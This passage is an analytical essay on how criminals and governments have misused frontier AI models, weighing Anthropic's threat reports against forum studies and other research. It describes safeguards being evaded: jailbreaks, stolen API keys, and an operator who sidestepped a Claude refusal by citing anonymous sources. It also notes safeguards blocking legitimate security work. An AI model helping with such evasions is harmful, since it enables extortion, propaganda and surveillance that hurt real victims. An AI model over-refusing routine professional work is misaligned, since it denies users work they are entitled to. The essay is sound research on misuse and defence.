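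Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, welcomed the indicators, which security teams can download as a spreadsheet, and said they covered every case. That seems too generous, because the account of one Chinese-speaking hacking group has no list of indicators. Maier also complained that the report "doubles as a product-defence piece", since Anthropic stresses that its newest and best-guarded models played almost no part in the misuse. Maier's other complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic can verify Claude's role without full logs or transcripts.

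The new lists are much like what Beaumont and djnn had asked for ten months earlier. Anthropic says it publishes out of a "responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", and does not appear to present the lists as an answer to its critics. It also does not seem to have added similar details for the earlier cases. The hash of the Russian-speaking developer's malware is apparently still not public.

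## What the cases show about misuse of frontier models

In August 2025 Anthropic concluded from its cases that AI lets people with few technical skills commit crimes that used to take years of training, and that it lets one person do the work of a whole criminal team. If true, the first conclusion would mean that new people will take up serious cybercrime, and the second that existing criminals will attack more victims.

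The skill claim is harder to prove because it depends on what somebody could have done without AI, and Anthropic has no record of that.

### Sorting the cases by skill

Three of the 2025 cases support the skill claim: the novice malware writer from March, the British ransomware seller and the North Korean remote workers.

According to Anthropic, North Korea used to train its remote workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could use. Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit. Its examples include workers asking how to use Outlook and what a smiley means. But another example is a question about how to set up Kafka, a system for moving large amounts of data, on a cluster of servers, which plenty of competent programmers would have to look up. The skills are also ordinary, mostly web programming and written English. The case suggests that AI helps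 underqualified people keep programming jobs, but it doesn't show that AI turns them into skilled hackers.

The ransomware seller is a better example because writing ransomware is a difficult and specifically criminal skill, but people without that skill could already commit the crime with rented or bought software. If Anthropic is right about this seller, Claude helped someone who would probably have been a ransomware customer to sell it instead. That would matter a great deal if many people did the same and their products worked, but Anthropic reports no victims. The March novice probably started from a ready-made toolkit, so Claude's help was only part of the reason for that progress.

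Most of the other actors already had technical skills. GTG-2002, the extortionist, gave Claude a file of preferred methods that included a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic's entry on the Russian-speaking developer is headed "No-code malware", but it describes someone who knew the inner workings of Windows well and relied on Claude to write the code. The actor in the Vietnamese campaign had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Anthropic also considered the owner of the stolen-card shop to be technically sophisticated, and wrote that the work would normally take a team of developers.

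These cases and the March influence network, with its 100-odd accounts, fit the scale claim better. The evidence is still indirect, because Anthropic sees accounts rather than people and has to infer that one person was behind them, and because nobody knows how long GTG-2002 would have needed without Claude. But the most damaging intrusions of 2025 came from people who were already capable.

### What criminals tell each other

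The main evidence against the skill claim comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied what criminals say to each other rather than what they ask a model. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed about 3,200 of them, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

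The researchers also had a language model label the threads, and it marked only 106 as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. They did not rely on that number as evidence against the skill claim, because they found that the model's specific labels were almost always wrong. Their conclusions rest mainly on their own reading and judgement.

Many forum users asked for free access to "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned much from these chatbots or built working tools with them. Most of the people who praised AI for coding could already program, and many were describing how they used it in their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners also had little reason to write new code, because working scripts were already available cheaply or for free.

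AI made more difference to schemes that earn a little money from each of many targets, such as fake social media accounts, websites built to collect advertising revenue, and some romance scams. Criminals had already automated much of this work, but they still reported a lot of manual effort. Some romance scammers also complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead of to them.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026. From January, many forum users took up Claude for coding, as the ordinary software industry did, but mostly for general programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Others announced a finished program and then found they couldn't make money from it. The researchers describe the benefit as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". The update strengthens their case, since better models could easily have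 made the original finding out of date, although the researchers read only 575 threads for it.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only forums anyone can join, so it largely misses invite-only groups, organised crime and government hackers. People who have found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found very little. That is reasonable, but their own evidence suggests the trade may also be small because criminals who can subscribe to products such as Claude Code have less need of a black market. When forum users asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the AI companies' own products.

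Their search could also miss people like the British ransomware seller. An advert with no mention of AI might never have entered the sample, even if Claude had written the whole product.

The study and Anthropic's reports can both be right, because they describe different people. If a thousand beginners tried to write malware with Claude and all but five gave up, the forums would be full of complaints, and Anthropic would report on the five who kept going.

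They disagree more seriously about how much AI will increase crime. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was never the main obstacle for most criminals, who depend more on administration, finding customers and getting the money out. If so, AI could make coding much easier without causing much more crime. The GTG-2002 case partly counters this argument, because Claude also sorted the stolen files, worked out what victims could afford and wrote the demands. The researchers saw almost no discussion of AI agents running this side of the business before 2026, but found some use of them for dull administrative work afterwards. A large increase in that kind of use would probably be a better warning sign than more novices writing malware.

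### Influence operations

The scale claim has its widest support in influence operations, though nobody has shown that the extra volume persuades more people.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine online manipulation campaigns for Graphika, a company that tracks them, and found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger but that their quality was still low. CopyCop, an operation linked to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its articles sometimes contained instructions to the model that its operators had forgotten to remove. Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views, yet some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

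The March network appears more careful than most of Graphika's examples, with consistent personas and prepared answers to accusations of being a bot. The difference may come partly from how people found the campaigns. Outside researchers often notice an operation because its output is clumsy, so they are more likely to miss a convincing one, while Anthropic could see the March operator at work. Graphika's examples may make AI propaganda look clumsier than it generally is. Like Graphika, Anthropic found no viral posts.

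In a late-2025 test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts connected fake accounts to commercial AI services that wrote posts, made images and videos, and published them. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) reports that, after the initial setup, the system ran without human help on every platform they tried. They calculated that €10 would pay for hundreds of videos and thousands of images.

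This makes the March operator's setup plausible and suggests that others could build something similar cheaply. But the researchers tested whether they could publish posts, not whether the posts persuaded anyone. They also did not test the feature Anthropic considered new, in which Claude chose how each account should respond to other people's posts.

In the same publication, Cyabra, which studies fake accounts, analyzes newer bots that come closer to this. Older bots mostly interacted with each other, while these comment on posts by journalists and influencers. In an online discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake. Its analysts believe a few well-placed comments can shape opinion, but they studied the accounts' behavior and did not measure its effect on readers' views.

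Anthropic's newer cases also suggest that finding an audience for propaganda is hard, even though writing it is now easy. In September 2026 Anthropic described about 70 fake news sites that it had traced to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles got little visible response. Operations backed by state media had the widest genuine reach. One Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic put its material on a local radio station every day.

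### How common the misuse is

Anthropic picks notable cases for its reports rather than typical ones, so the reports cannot show how common misuse is. Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 banned accounts is the closest thing to a count. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK's list of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

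Their figures make the August report's lead case, GTG-2002, look unusual even among banned accounts. Malware development was the most common specific use, found in 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude as GTG-2002 did for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the others used Claude to prepare for attacks rather than to carry them out.

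The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign of more dangerous use, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. An account can also score high without a known victim, so higher scores don't necessarily mean more successful attacks. Because the figures are percentages, they also don't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

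The analysis gives the skill claim some support. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score, and Guru and colleagues concluded that the people who get the most help from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. But the score measures how worrying someone's use of Claude looked, and does not compare what that person could do with and without it.

The sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, as well as banned users whose activity it could not describe in enough detail. Somebody who asked two clumsy questions and gave up would leave little to classify, so the sample probably contains too many persistent users. It may also contain too few of the best attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that capable attackers may use other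 companies' models or freely available ones to avoid being watched. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is larger.

### Evidence from 2026

The September 2026 cases are more serious than those of 2025 and especially strengthen the claim about scale. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who pursued 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The same person built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name.

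Governments have also used AI to do surveillance with fewer people. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people from mobile operators' data. In China, one office with an AI assistant had replaced many teams of analysts in gathering intelligence on religious affairs, and it produced thousands of investigations a month.

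The cases support a narrower claim than Anthropic's heading for one part of its report, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", or CyberScoop's summary that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for new software flaws were undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic itself writes that the attacks were of familiar kinds and that "the economics of the attacks have changed" because AI now does work that used to need many people, which is again a claim about scale.

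There is better evidence that AI can add to what skilled criminals can do. The Chinese-speaking group's search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) describes another case, which Google reported in May 2026. A criminal group had used a chatbot to find a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the extra check many services make after a password. Google says it caught the group before any mass attack and does not think its own model, Gemini, was involved.

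Google's finding matters because it comes from another company and concerns a model that was probably not Google's own. It also goes beyond the forum evidence, in which Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. But the group was preparing a mass attack, so its members were hardly novices. AI may well be extending what capable criminals can do before it does much for beginners.

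All of this evidence may soon be out of date. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, played almost no part in the September cases, so those cases show what people did with weaker models.

### What the cases show about safeguards

Anthropic usually banned the accounts, but often late. The Vietnamese campaign had lasted nine months, and the full August report mentions extra monitoring and intelligence sharing in that case but no ban. Anthropic said GTG-2002 had potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month.

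Banning an account also does little to stop someone who is using another person's. The hacktivist worked for a month with API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. These keys are passwords that let software use a model, so the activity would have looked to Anthropic as if it came from the customers. Hackers linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks.

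A refusal does not always stop an operator. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

The best evidence that safeguards do some good comes from people trying to defeat them. Anthropic's reports naturally contain little about those who gave up, but Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had grown frustrated with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. From late 2024, jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The free models that people could run themselves were slower and generally much worse. The researchers concluded that safeguards will not stop a determined attacker but make misuse troublesome enough to prevent many people from building a business on it.

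The finding that novices have gained little from AI is hard to interpret, because some may have failed for lack of the skill to use Claude's help and others because they could not get Claude to help them. If safeguards account for much of the failure, novices could gain a lot more from an equally capable model without safeguards.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some requests in real time on its most capable models and asks security professionals to go through a verification programme for riskier work. But when Mishcon de Reya tested Fable, it found that the safeguards also interrupted legitimate security specialists doing routine tasks.
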